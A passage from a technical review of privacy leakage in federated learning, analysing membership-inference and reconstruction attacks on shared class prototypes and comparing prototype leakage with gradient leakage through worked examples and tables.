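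Subtraction is unnecessary in ProtoFSSL because the server forwards individual prototypes. In each round, it chooses some of the previous round's clients as helpers and sends their prototypes to the other clients, which use them to label their own unlabelled data. The clients also receive the global model, which is probably a good approximation of the encoder that produced a helper's prototypes, although the helper used its own locally trained weights. The server has the exact encoder, because each client sends its weights along with its prototypes.

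### Testing whether a person is in the average

In membership inference, the attacker already has the record. If the client used it, its embedding makes up 1/n of the prototype, and the attacker can test for that small contribution.

The attacker first subtracts the typical embedding for the class from both the candidate's embedding and the prototype, to find how each differs from an average pneumonia scan. The score is the inner product of these two differences, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

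Suppose a class has three scans whose centred embeddings are (1, −1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1). Their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1). If a scan's score is the inner product of its centred embedding with this average, the first scan scores 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. A scan outside the class with centred embedding (1, 1, 1, −1) scores 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 − 1 = 0. The first scan scores higher because the average includes its own embedding.

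With realistic data, non-members do not all score zero, so the test depends on whether a member's advantage is distinguishable from chance variation. Suppose the embedding has d independent features, each with variance 1.

1. A member's score includes its inner product with itself, divided by n. The d squared features average 1 each, so this contributes about d/n.
2. The inner product of two unrelated embeddings averages zero and has a variance of d. A non-member's score is the average of n of these, so it has a variance of d/n and a standard deviation of √(d/n). A member's score varies by about the same amount.
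3. The gap between members and non-members, in standard deviations, is therefore (d/n) / √(d/n) = √(d/n).

The table gives the results for a prototype of 512 numbers. The last two columns assume that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Examples in the class | Gap in standard deviations | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1 | Over 99% | Over 0.99 |
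| 100 | 2.3 | 47% | 0.95 |
| 800 | 0.8 | 6% | 0.71 |

Under these assumptions, averaging 100 examples is far from enough to hide them. Shorter prototypes reveal less. FedProto's MNIST prototypes had only 50 numbers, so the gap for 100 examples would be 0.7 instead of 2.3.

### The same attack on published DNA averages

This test comes from genetics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that an average over many people's DNA can reveal whether a particular person contributed to it. Studies of inherited disease had often published how common each genetic variant was among their participants, on the assumption that such averages would hide individuals. Homer and colleagues checked whether a person's DNA was closer to a mixture's average or to that of a reference population at each of hundreds of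 thousands of positions in the genome. One comparison reveals almost nothing, but by combining them they identified people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in the mixture.

The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by restricting access to such averages, according to Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*. Visscher and Hill also showed that how well the test can perform depends, as with prototypes, on the ratio of independent measurements to people. To find 80% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, the attacker needs a ratio of about 6, which a prototype of 512 independent features would reach when averaged over about 85 examples.

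*A Prospective Analysis of Genetic Variants Associated with Human Lifespan*, which used data from AncestryDNA customers, gives this ratio as a reason for releasing statistics on only some of the variants studied.

The attacker must also estimate the typical embedding for the class. Visscher and Hill show that using N* reference people to test a group of N multiplies the squared gap by N*/(N + N*). For a class of 100 scans, an attacker with 100 other pneumonia scans would face a gap of 1.6 instead of 2.3. The server can estimate the typical embedding by averaging the prototypes that other clients send for the class, if all clients use the same encoder.

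Dwork and colleagues proved that an attack of this kind can work with just one reference example. The attacker scores the candidate and the reference against the published average, and flags the candidate if its score is higher by more than a set threshold. The attack works even when the average is considerably distorted, and the proof covers both normally distributed and binary features. However, the number of features has to grow with the square of the number of examples, rather than in proportion to it. They conclude that "aggregation should not be assumed to provide privacy on its own", which directly contradicts the privacy argument for FedProto.

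### Why real prototypes should leak less than the formula suggests

The assumption of independent features is probably wrong for a trained encoder, because several features may respond to the same shape or texture. Correlation does not change the average advantage of members, but it makes the scores of both members and non-members more variable, because a chance resemblance in one feature repeats in the features correlated with it.

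In an extreme case, the 512 features might be 32 features that each appear 16 times. The gap would then be √(32/n), which is 1.3 standard deviations for 20 examples instead of 5.1. More generally, the effective number of features is d / (1 + (d − 1)r²), where r² is the average squared correlation between pairs. If every pair of the 512 features has a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 84.

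An attacker can recover some of this loss by decorrelating the features. This requires estimating 130,816 pairwise correlations, which takes a large set of reference images. Decorrelation does not help where one feature exactly duplicates another.

Correlation also makes it harder to choose a threshold. *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) applied Homer and colleagues' test to 200 women who belonged to neither group. A threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate wrongly flagged 69% of them. Members' and non-members' scores still differed clearly, so a better threshold would have worked, but an attacker would need data from suitable non-members to find it. The scores shifted further for people from other populations.

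Differences between hospitals could cause a similar problem. If hospital A's scanner gives its images an unusual contrast, any scan from A may score highly against A's prototype, whether or not A trained on it. The test would then detect which hospital a scan came from rather than whether it was in the training set.

Other effects could help the attacker. Homer and colleagues found that close relatives of people in two-person mixtures also had raised scores. By analogy, a different scan of the same patient might be enough to detect membership. The encoder may also treat its training images differently from new ones, which would give the attacker a clue unrelated to averaging. The formula is therefore a guide to how leakage changes with class size, but it does not predict how well a real attack will do. Sk and colleagues measured a ROC-AUC of only 0.62 for an attack on unprotected prototypes.

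### Which classes a client has, and how many examples

The server doesn't need an attack to see which classes each client holds, and the timing of a client's prototypes can reveal even more. When a hospital sends its first prototype for a rare disease, the server learns that the hospital has just recorded a case. If there was only one patient, the server also receives that patient's embedding.

If the server also receives example counts for weighted averaging, it can use them in other attacks. It can identify which prototypes come from only a few patients, and it has the value of n needed to calculate the embedding of a newly added scan.

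Even if clients keep their counts secret, the server may be able to estimate them, because averages of small samples vary more. With 512 features of variance 1, the expected squared distance between a prototype averaged from n examples and the true class average is 512/n, or 25.6 for 20 examples and 5.1 for 100. If the server measures a squared distance of 25, it can estimate that the client has about 20 examples. Differences between hospitals' patients or scanners also add distance, so this method would tend to underestimate the counts.

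Peers see less than the server does. If a hospital receives a global prototype for a disease it does not treat, it learns that at least one other hospital treats that disease, but it can tell which one only if the federation has just two hospitals.

A system that protects prototypes may still leave class counts unprotected. Sk and colleagues, for example, add noise to the prototypes but treat the class counts as public.

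### If the encoder is secret

Keeping the encoder secret prevents an attacker from directly testing images against a prototype. Hospital A can still obtain hospital B's embedding, (7, 1, 2), by subtraction, but it can't tell what kind of scan would produce it. The server also can't compute a candidate's embedding for a membership test. Tan and colleagues' claim that attackers need the local models therefore has some merit.

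However, keeping the encoder secret does not hide which classes a client holds. The server can also match embeddings across clients even if nobody can interpret them. If two hospitals use the same secret encoder and each adds the same scan, the server can extract the same vector from both and conclude that they share a patient.

An attacker may also be able to approximate the encoder, most easily by downloading the public network that the client started from. The copy is exact only if the client never changes the encoder. In Tan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, FedProto raised the pretrained network's accuracy from 27.55% to 79.1%, so training probably changed the encoder considerably.

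A peer can use its own encoder as a substitute, because FedProto pulls all clients' prototypes for a class towards the same point. A server could train a similar substitute on public images, with the global prototypes as targets.

But two encoders can agree on class averages and still disagree on individual images. Ten class prototypes span at most nine dimensions of a 512-dimensional space, so the encoders could place all ten in the same positions and still represent the differences between patients in unrelated ways in the other 503. A substitute encoder might therefore produce a typical pneumonia scan but not a particular patient's, unless both encoders started from the same weights.

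With enough pairs of images and embeddings, an attacker can train a decoder without having the encoder. The attacker in Hashimoto and colleagues' test got such pairs because the devices had to exchange embeddings of a shared set of images during training. Prototype methods do not normally provide these pairs, but an attacker could create one by getting a known scan added to a hospital's data and comparing the prototypes before and after. This works only with a fixed encoder and yields one pair at a time, so training a decoder this way would be slow.

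Finally, the encoder has to stay secret after training ends. If a hospital later publishes its model, anyone who kept its last set of prototypes can start testing images against them.

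## What have attacks on shared prototypes recovered?

Most of the evidence on what attackers can recover from prototypes shared without added noise comes from four tests. None produced a recognisable private image. In one, the attacker recovered the average values of network-traffic features quite accurately. In another, the attacker could tell somewhat better than chance whether an image was in a client's training set.

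Xu and colleagues and Zhang, Duan and colleagues attacked their own methods, ReBaFL and MPFT. In *PROTEAN*, Chennoufi, Han and colleagues (2025) also attacked their own system, in which organisations jointly train a network intrusion detector. In *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked FedProto as a baseline for their proposed defence. The attacker could use the encoder in all four tests.

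| Method attacked | Data | Examples per prototype | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBaFL | CIFAR-10 photographs | Not stated | Appearance of the reconstructions | Nothing recognisable |
| MPFT | One picture from each client | 1 | Appearance of the reconstructions | Nothing recognisable |
| PROTEAN | Network traffic | Not stated | Squared error against the class's average record | 15 to 21 times smaller than for a random guess |
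| FedProto | Office-Caltech photographs | Not stated | Match between embeddings | Cosine similarity of 0.9999 |
| FedProto | Office-Caltech photographs | Not stated | Membership inference | ROC-AUC of 0.673 |

### Attempts to reconstruct images

Xu and colleagues tried three attacks on ReBaFL's prototypes. The first trained a plain decoder, and the second used a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and regenerate images. The third adapted GRNN, a method built for gradients, which trains an image generator until its images would produce the same message the client sent. They present the results only as images, without a score, and conclude that prototypes leak no considerable information about the raw data.

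The paper does not report how many images were averaged into each prototype. In its main experiments, each client held 500 images of each of two classes. If the attacks used prototypes from those experiments, they were almost certain to fail, because one picture cannot resemble 500 different photographs. At best, a decoder could produce a blurred, typical member of the class.

In the MPFT test, Zhang, Duan and colleagues gave the attacker a much better chance by building each prototype from a single image, so averaging offered no protection. The attacker searched for an image whose embedding matched the prototype. After a million steps, which took nearly eight hours per image, the result still did not show the main features of the original. They reason that a prototype averaged over many images would be even harder to invert.

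That reasoning holds only if the attack failed because the embedding contained too little information. It may instead have failed because the search was poor. Fan and colleagues and Valadi and colleagues disagree over the same ambiguity in attacks on gradients. The search used no image prior, not even total variation, so nothing steered it towards a realistic image. Running it for longer would not fix this, because once the embedding matches the prototype, the search has nothing left to improve, even if the image is noise.

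The result matters most for MPFT, because its clients can send the embeddings of individual images. Eight hours of computing would not deter an attacker who wanted a particular patient's scan.

### A matching embedding is not a recovered image

Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar search against FedProto and reported an apparently opposite result. Each client added small trainable adapters to a pretrained vision transformer with fixed weights. Each of the four clients held pictures from a different source. The attacker used the client's own encoder, including the adapters, which a FedProto server would not normally have. The search also penalised total variation and ran for up to 10,000 steps.

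On Office-Caltech, a collection of object photographs, the reconstructed inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the target prototypes. Each was closer to the prototype of the correct class than to any other. The same was true on Digits, which combines four kinds of digit image, and PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

These scores compare embeddings with embeddings, so they do not show that any private image leaked. With the toy encoder from the previous section, the images (2, 3, 1) and (5, 0, 1) had the same embedding. An attacker who returned the second when the private image was the first would score a perfect cosine similarity of 1 with two of the three pixels wrong. A real encoder allows many more wrong images to match, because a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values and the search has to match only 512 numbers.

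The perfect class score is no further evidence of leakage, because an input whose embedding almost equals a prototype is bound to be closer to that prototype than to the others. The server also already had the class, because clients label their prototypes.

A third measure, a Fréchet distance, does use the private data, comparing the average and spread of the reconstructions' embeddings with those of real images in the class. But it cannot be used to link a reconstruction to a particular image. And even if every reconstruction's embedding matched the prototype exactly, the distance would not be zero, because the embeddings of real images vary around their average.

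The MPFT and FedProto results are therefore compatible. Zhang, Duan and colleagues judged the images but gave no figures for how well the embeddings matched, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the match but did not compare the images. Both attacks may have produced inputs that fitted the prototype but looked nothing like the original. The FedProto test does show that an attacker with the exact encoder can match a prototype easily. It remains unclear whether the attacker could then use a better image prior to pick out the right image from all those that fit.

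### What would show that an image had leaked

A convincing test would compare each reconstruction with the client's own images and with similar images the client never used. Suppose researchers have 100 pneumonia scans and compute a prototype from 50 of them, chosen at random. They then run the attack and find which of the 100 scans most resembles the reconstruction. If the reconstruction shows only a typical pneumonia scan, the closest match will be one of the 50 used scans about half the time. If the closest match is a used scan in 90% of repeated trials, the prototype has leaked information about the particular scans used to compute it.

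The researchers should also run the attack on a prototype from a different set of patients, because an image generator could produce convincing pictures of the right class even from random noise. Guo and colleagues' generator did this in their work on gradients.

Finally, the test should vary the number of images per prototype, for example 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100. This would show how large a class has to be before reconstructions stop resembling individual patients. None of the four tests did this, although that minimum size is the main thing a hospital would need to know before deciding which prototypes to send.

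The attacks could also be stronger. *FedPix* (2026), in which clients share a transformed version of each input, at least tests a trained restoration network as well as a search.

### Recovering an average traffic record

In PROTEAN, each client sends the server its whole intrusion-detection model and one prototype for each type of attack on its network. To reconstruct private data, the server searches for a traffic record whose embedding matches a prototype. Chennoufi and colleagues compared this record only with the average of the client's records for that class, measuring the distance between them.

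| Dataset | Squared error, random guess | Squared error, reconstruction | PSNR, random guess | PSNR, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-IIoTID (industrial devices) | 1,113 | 74 | 11.8 dB | 31.8 dB |
| 5G-NIDD (5G test network) | 1,380 | 67 | 14.1 dB | 33.2 dB |

Here PSNR measures the error in each feature relative to that feature's range. The scores correspond to a typical error of 2–3% of the range, compared with 20–26% for a random guess. A traffic record has far fewer values than a photograph, which may be why matching the embedding was enough to get close to the real values.

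Chennoufi and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction attack can recover a summary of each class but not the data itself. They did not compare the reconstructions with individual records, so this conclusion is untested. If a client has only one record of some type of attack, the class average is that record. If a class consists of nearly identical records, as a flood of automated requests might, the average will be close to many of them. Small classes matter here because PROTEAN is meant to help organisations detect rare attacks. Averaging the error over all of a client's classes could hide a near-exact reconstruction in one of them.

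Comparing the reconstruction with a random guess may overstate the harm of the privacy attack. Someone who knows what a typical flood attack looks like could beat a random guess without seeing any prototype. The reconstruction would show that a prototype reveals something about a particular organisation only if it were closer to that organisation's average than public records of the same kind of attack are.

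Even an average can be sensitive, however. Chennoufi and colleagues mention that organisations want to keep their network structure and security posture private, and the average profile of the attacks an organisation faces could give clues to both. For a hospital that trained on patient tables, the equivalent would be the average age, blood pressure and test results of its patients with a given disease. Their conclusion that sharing prototypes "does not reveal sensitive training data features" is therefore too strong.

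### Membership inference

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell which images a FedProto client had trained on. The attacker computes a candidate image's embedding and measures its squared distance from the client's prototype. The attack is more likely to flag the image as a member of the training set if this distance is small. The table gives the results without noise, with standard deviations in brackets.

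| Dataset | ROC-AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Caltech | 0.673 (0.012) | 3.0% (2.0) |
| Digits | 0.609 (0.022) | 6.1% (7.2) |
| PACS | 0.564 (0.011) | 1.9% (0.4) |

The ROC-AUC is above chance on all three datasets, and close to the 0.62 that Sk and colleagues measured in their own test. But the attack confidently identifies few members. If an attacker applied the Office-Caltech attack to 1,000 candidates, of whom 100 were members, it would flag three members and nine non-members at a 1% false-positive rate. The share of members found also varies so much on Office-Caltech and Digits that it is hard to distinguish from the 1% that random guessing would find.

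Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report an "advantage" of 0.45 on Office-Caltech, meaning the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate at one threshold. This measure is probably inflated, because it was still 0.27 after added noise had reduced the ROC-AUC to about 0.5, where an attacker should have almost no advantage.

The leakage is far below what the formula in the previous section predicts. Office-Caltech has about 2,500 images across ten classes and four sources. With 30% of them used for training, each prototype would be the average of about 19 images. For such a prototype with 512 independent features, the formula predicts a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

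Correlated features probably explain part of the difference, but so does the attack's assumption that images closer to the prototype are more likely to be members. Distance from the prototype depends mostly on how unusual an image is, whether or not the client used it. Suppose each embedding is a single number and a client's three scans have the values 0, 2 and 10, so the prototype is their mean, 4. The third scan is 6 away from the prototype, while a scan the client never used, with the value 5, is only 1 away. The attack would rank the unused scan as more likely to be a member than the third scan.

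The cost of this can be worked out for d independent, normally distributed features with variance 1.

1. The squared distance from the prototype averages d(1 − 1/n) for a member and d(1 + 1/n) for a non-member, a difference of 2d/n.
2. The squared distance has a standard deviation of about √(2d), because some images are more unusual than others.
3. The gap between members and non-members, in standard deviations, is therefore about (2d/n) / √(2d) = √(2d)/n.

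The inner-product test in the previous section had a gap of √(d/n), which shrinks much more slowly as the class grows. The next table compares the two for 512 features.

| Examples in the class | Gap, inner product | Gap, distance | ROC-AUC, inner product | ROC-AUC, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1 | 1.6 | Over 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The attack on FedProto therefore used a weak test, and a better one might find more members with the same prototypes.

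Some of the leakage may come from training rather than averaging. The clients trained their adapters on the member images, which may have moved those images' embeddings closer to the centre of their class than the embeddings of new images. The results on Digits and PACS are weak evidence of this. MNIST, one of the four parts of Digits, has 70,000 images, while all of PACS has about 10,000, so most prototypes on Digits probably averaged more images. Yet the attack had a higher ROC-AUC on Digits. If training is responsible, MPFT's fixed encoder would leak less in this way.

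The reported averages may also hide the clients most at risk. The smallest source in Office-Caltech, a set of digital SLR photographs, has only 157 images. A client training on 30% of them would have about five images per class, so its prototypes should reveal much more about the images used to compute them than the prototypes of a client with 30 or more per class.

### Other messages sent with the prototypes

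An attack on prototypes alone can underestimate what a system leaks. For example, ReBaFL and PROTEAN clients send model weights as well as prototypes, and neither test combined the two.

The problem is clearer in FKPL, a method that Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) present in *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew*. Each group of clients with similar data first trains its own encoder. The server then joins these encoders into one large encoder, freezes its weights and sends it to every client. Each client returns class prototypes and "virtual features", on which the server trains a classifier.

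Wu, Ji and colleagues consider both a curious server and a curious peer. The peer uses subtraction to obtain the average prototype of the other clients in its group, then tries to invert it. The researchers state that their measurements apply only to the attacks they tested.

The virtual features may be more revealing than the prototypes. Each one mixes a single image's embedding, in random proportions, with a group's prototype for the same class. For every image, the client sends one mixture for each group that has the class. The server knows the prototypes but not the proportions, and with two groups this is enough to recover the embedding.

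Suppose an image has the embedding (4, 2, 1) and the two groups' prototypes are (0, 2, 1) and (4, 6, 1). The client mixes the embedding half and half with the first prototype to get (2, 2, 1), then mixes 75% of the embedding with 25% of the second prototype to get (4, 3, 1). The embedding must lie on the line from each prototype through its mixture. Points on the first line have the form (x, 2, 1), and points on the second have the form (4, y, 1), so the lines meet at the original embedding, (4, 2, 1).

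With hundreds of features, lines from different images almost never cross, so the server can also work out which mixtures came from the same image. Attacking the mixtures one at a time would not reveal which ones share an image.

FKPL clients also send a summary of their raw images, which the server uses to form the groups. For each class, the client shrinks its images to 32 × 32 pixels and computes their main singular vectors, which are patterns that combine to approximate the images. If a class has only one image and the client sends a vector for that class, the vector is the shrunken image with its brightness rescaled, so the server could view it without an inversion attack.

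### How much do the failed attacks prove?

Attacks on prototypes may fail because prototypes reveal little about individual images. Xu and colleagues give three reasons: a short feature vector contains much less private information than a gradient, averaging can hide what is particular to each image, and a deep network's many non-linear steps make it hard to recover an image by matching features alone.

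The argument from averaging is the strongest, at least for reconstruction from large classes. When a prototype averages hundreds of varied images, an attack is unlikely to recover any one of them. But averaging gives no protection to a class with one image, and of the four tests, only the MPFT test clearly covered that case.

The length of the vector is less reassuring, because face-recognition systems identify people from vectors of 128 or 512 numbers. A vector too short to store a picture can still single out a person. Face-recognition encoders are trained to distinguish people and pneumonia classifiers are not, but a classifier's embedding may still retain some of the same detail.

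The FedProto test shows that the non-linear steps do not stop an attacker from matching a prototype, though many images may match equally well. An image prior is meant to help choose among them, but none of these attacks used a strong pretrained one. Early attacks on gradients had similar weaknesses, and later ones recovered more from the same kind of message.

Xu, Zhang, Chennoufi and their colleagues each had an incentive to find that attacks failed, because this made the new method they were presenting look better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had the opposite incentive, because their defence is useful only if undefended prototypes leak. Their modest membership results are therefore some evidence that prototypes leak little. However, their attack was simple, and it appears to have treated each of the 20 training rounds separately, when a server could combine what it learned from all of them.

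As of early December 2026, no paper appears to be dedicated to attacks on shared class prototypes, although relevant work may exist under another name, such as feature inversion. A dedicated attack paper would be more informative because its authors would have a strong incentive to find the most effective method.

The use of prototypes is growing quickly in medicine. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts 486 medical-imaging studies that use them, 401 of them from 2024 or later. Many of these studies do not involve federated learning, but the survey lists alignment between sites "without sharing raw images" among the benefits of prototypes.

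In some of these models, a prototype represents one part of an image, such as the edge of a lesion, and is meant to show clinicians what the model compared a new scan with. If hospitals exchanged such prototypes, the argument from averaging would not apply, because these prototypes are not class averages, and a recipient might be able to see part of a patient's scan without an attack.

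## Do prototypes leak less than gradients when the two are compared fairly?

Prototypes do not always leak less than gradients. Prototypes of large classes probably do, although no published experiment appears to have measured this under matched conditions. In one special case the two carry almost exactly the same information, and a prototype made from a single example can reveal more than a gradient.

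### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Earlier results cannot settle whether prototypes leak less than gradients. Fan and colleagues recovered recognisable images of tissue slides from gradients, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues recovered nothing recognisable from prototypes, but the two teams used different images, networks and attacks.

A fair test would compute the gradient and the prototype from the same examples. Otherwise it may only compare averages over different numbers of examples, such as a gradient from one scan and a prototype from 100. Both should also come from the same encoder, because some networks resist inversion much better than others.

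A fair comparison should give the attacker the same labels, public images and image generator whether it attacks gradients or prototypes. It is harder to equalise what the attackers know about the encoder, because a server that receives updates already has the model and a FedProto server may not. Giving both attackers the encoder tests whether the prototype itself is safer. Giving it only to the attacker who sees updates tests whether the whole system is safer, but any reduction in leakage may then come more from keeping the encoder secret than from averaging.

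The comparison also depends on the number of rounds. If the encoder is fixed and a client's data do not change, the client's prototypes are the same in every round, so the server learns nothing from a second copy. It does learn more from a second gradient, because the classifier head has changed and now weights the same embeddings differently. With 100 examples in ten classes, the server gets nine independent combinations of the embeddings from each gradient on the full data. After 12 rounds it has 108 combinations of 100 unknown embeddings, but still only ten averages from the prototypes. This count no longer rules out an attack, though it does not prove that one would work.

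Finally, the two methods should be compared at the same accuracy. A client can prevent all leakage by sending nothing, so lower leakage is little evidence in a method's favor if its accuracy is also lower. Le and colleagues suggest reporting attacks on shared prototypes together with the accuracy at each site.

Even then, the result depends on how well each attack happens to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretically Understanding Data Reconstruction Leakage in Federated Learning*, argue that reconstruction attacks perform too unstably to be compared fairly by experiment. They propose comparing mathematical bounds on each attack's error instead, and use them to show that iDLG is inherently stronger than the original gradient-matching attack. Both attacks work on gradients, so comparing gradients with prototypes this way would still require a similar bound for prototypes.

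### Prototypes sent alongside updates

Clients in ReBaFL, FedPLVM, CAFedCL and PROTEAN send both a model update and prototypes. Sending both can never leak less than sending the update alone, because the server can ignore the prototypes. Xu and colleagues' claim that ReBaFL's prototypes do not raise high privacy risks can therefore mean, at most, that the prototypes add little to what the update already leaks.

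The same limit applies when Chennoufi and colleagues contrast their attack on PROTEAN's prototypes with the more precise reconstructions in earlier research.

*FedeCouple* (2025) avoids the extra message by having each client use the global encoder to compute its own reference point for each class, which it keeps locally. In the paper's reconstruction test, clients exposed more information when they uploaded class centroids along with gradients.

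Protecting only the prototypes does not prevent leakage from model updates. In the system that Sk and colleagues propose, clients exchange model updates before they release noisy prototypes, and the formal privacy guarantee covers only the prototypes.

### When a gradient already contains the prototypes

Prototypes reveal nothing beyond what a gradient reveals if the server can calculate them from that gradient. It can calculate their exact values if three conditions hold: the classifier head starts with all its weights and biases at zero, the client computes one gradient on all its data, and the client has no examples of at least one class.

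With a zero head, the model gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. The error signal for a class is then 1/C − 1 on its own examples and 1/C on all others. The head's weight gradient has one row per class, and each row is the average of the embeddings multiplied by these error signals:

row for class c = μ̄/C − (n_c/n) × μ_c.

Here n is the client's number of examples, n_c is the number in class c, μ_c is the prototype of class c, and μ̄ is the mean of all the client's embeddings. The bias gradient for class c is 1/C − n_c/n, from which the server can compute the class's share of the data. The server also needs μ̄, which it can get from the row for any class the client lacks, because n_c is zero and the row is μ̄/C.

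Suppose there are three classes, and a client has equal numbers of examples of classes 1 and 2 and none of class 3. Its prototypes are (2, 0) and (0, 4), so the mean of all its embeddings is (1, 2). The server receives these gradients:

| Class | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2/3, 2/3) | −1/6 |
| 2 | (1/3, −4/3) | −1/6 |
| 3 | (1/3, 2/3) | 1/3 |

1. The server subtracts each bias gradient from 1/3 to get the class shares: 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Class 3 is therefore missing.
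2. It subtracts the row for class 1 from the row for class 3, which gives (1, 0). This is the share of class 1 multiplied by its prototype.
3. It divides by 1/2 to get the prototype, (2, 0). The same steps for class 2 give (0, 2), and then (0, 4).

In this case, the prototypes reveal no more than the gradient, and the gradient adds only the class shares. The error signal reaches the encoder only through the head's weights, which are all zero, so the encoder's gradient is also zero. Anyone with the prototypes and the class shares could therefore calculate the entire gradient. Clients that send example counts with their prototypes already disclose the class shares.

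A malicious server could create these conditions by setting the head to zero and adding an output for a class that no client has.

After the first training step, the head is no longer zero and the relationship becomes approximate. In Xu and colleagues' formula for an update to the head, each example of a class has a weight of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct class. Suppose a class has three scans with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.8, so the third scan accounts for about 98% of the class's own contribution to the row. A prototype gives all three scans equal weight. The gradient of a partly trained model can therefore expose an unusual patient whom a prototype would hide, although examples of other classes also contribute to the row and blur it.

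Several papers use this relationship in attacks or defences. *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* (2020) estimates a class's average embedding by multiplying that class's row by a factor that depends on the number of local training steps. This estimate can be inaccurate because it ignores μ̄. In the example above, flipping the sign of class 1's row gives (2/3, −2/3), which points 45 degrees away from the true prototype. *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (2022) uses a similar approximation to recover features from gradients averaged over a batch.

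A gradient from a small batch can reveal more than a prototype, because many classes may have only one example in the batch. *Maximum Knowledge Orthogonality Reconstruction with Gradients in Federated Learning* (2023) gives the expected number of examples that are the only one of their class in a batch of K as K × Σ p(1 − p)^(K−1), summed over the classes, where p is each class's share of the data. For a batch of 64, this is about 34 with 100 equally common classes and less than 0.1 with ten. An attacker who can separate the classes' contributions would recover individual embeddings with 100 classes and class averages with ten. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) extends the recovery of a single image's embedding to images whose training labels are not simply one class.

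### When a prototype reveals more than a gradient

If the client has examples of every class, no row gives the server μ̄. Suppose a client has one scan from each of two classes, with embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 4). With a zero head, the row for class 1 is (−1/2, 1) and the row for class 2 is (1/2, −1). A client with embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 5) would send the same gradient. The server can compute the difference between the two embeddings from the gradient, but it cannot determine which pair the client has. The prototypes would give it both embeddings exactly.

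The difference can be larger in ordinary training. Suppose hospital A has 300 scans, only one of which shows a rare disease, and all hospitals use the same fixed public encoder. The hospital's prototype for that disease is then the embedding of that one scan. Anyone with a copy of the scan could run it through the encoder, compare the result with the prototype, and confirm with near certainty that the hospital used it.

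If the hospital instead sends a model update after five epochs with batches of 20, the rare scan appears in five of the 75 training steps, as one of 20 examples each time. The server sees only the total change. This update can still leak information about the scan, because training on it moves the head's row for the rare disease towards its embedding. But the other 299 scans also change that row. To test for the rare scan reliably, the server would have to account for their effects without having seen them.

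The client can avoid this by not sending a prototype for the class. Kim and colleagues suggest this for clients with very few labelled examples, and argue that little is lost because a prototype made from so few examples is unreliable anyway. But their argument may not hold for a rare disease if no other hospital has more cases.

### Experiments that compare different messages

Researchers have compared model updates with other kinds of messages for several years. *Sharing Models or Coresets* (2020) used membership inference to compare sharing a model with sharing a coreset, a small set of points that stands in for the full data. The paper presents this as an initial comparison because no comprehensive one existed.

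*A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (2023) tested a wider range of methods with ten clients and small images. In two of these methods, FedMD and FedED, clients send only their models' class scores on a shared set of public images. The attacker had to distinguish 5,000 members from 5,000 non-members, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| What clients send | Model accuracy | Membership attack accuracy |
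|---|---|---|
| Model weights (FedAvg) | 66.8% | 65.5% |
| Updates rounded to 4 bits (FedPAQ) | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Scores on public images (FedMD) | 47.5% | 51.8% |
| Scores on public images (FedED) | 43.4% | 50.8% |
| Model weights, with noise in training | 61.2% | 52.1% |
| Model weights, with random cropping of images | 73.2% | 53.5% |

Score sharing seems much more private in the first four rows, but its models are also much less accurate. The last two rows show why the comparison has to include accuracy. With a little noise in training, FedAvg leaked about as much membership information as FedMD and was still almost 14 points more accurate. Random cropping, a standard training technique, lowered FedAvg's leakage almost as far and raised its accuracy. However, the attacker still reconstructed images closer to real ones with FedAvg than with FedMD, and noise barely changed this.

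The survey also covers FKD, in which clients send their average scores for each class. Of the methods tested, FKD is the closest to sharing prototypes. The authors knew of no earlier attack that used only such averages, so they assumed that the attacker would guess at random. FKD therefore appears more robust than the other methods in the results, but its robustness was assumed rather than measured.

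*Selective Knowledge Sharing for Privacy-Preserving Federated Distillation without A Good Teacher* (2023) found that reconstruction from model parameters leaked more than reconstruction from scores. Sending only the predicted class exposed less than sending the scores for every class, but an attacker could still infer how a client's examples were distributed across classes.

### FedPix

*FedPix* (October 2026) claims "less leakage" in its title and compares its method with FedAvg, but it does not test class prototypes. Its clients send one small image and a label for every training example. By default, the encoder shrinks a colour photograph from 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values) to 8 × 8 (192 values). The server trains the encoder to keep the information the classifier needs while making the small image look unlike the original.

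In three of the other baselines (CollabDM, FedDM and FedSD2C), clients share synthetic or condensed data. The last is split federated learning, in which clients send the intermediate features of each image. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who searched for matching inputs reconstructed images from these features at 38.8 dB, an error of about 3 on a 0–255 scale. The same attack reached only 10.9 dB on the small images from FedPix. So replacing gradients with another message can be very unsafe if that message keeps most of the image.

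The paper leaves the reconstruction results for FedAvg blank and notes that this does not mean FedAvg is immune. The experiment therefore cannot show whether FedPix's images leak less than model updates. The two methods had almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 65.6% and 66.0%.

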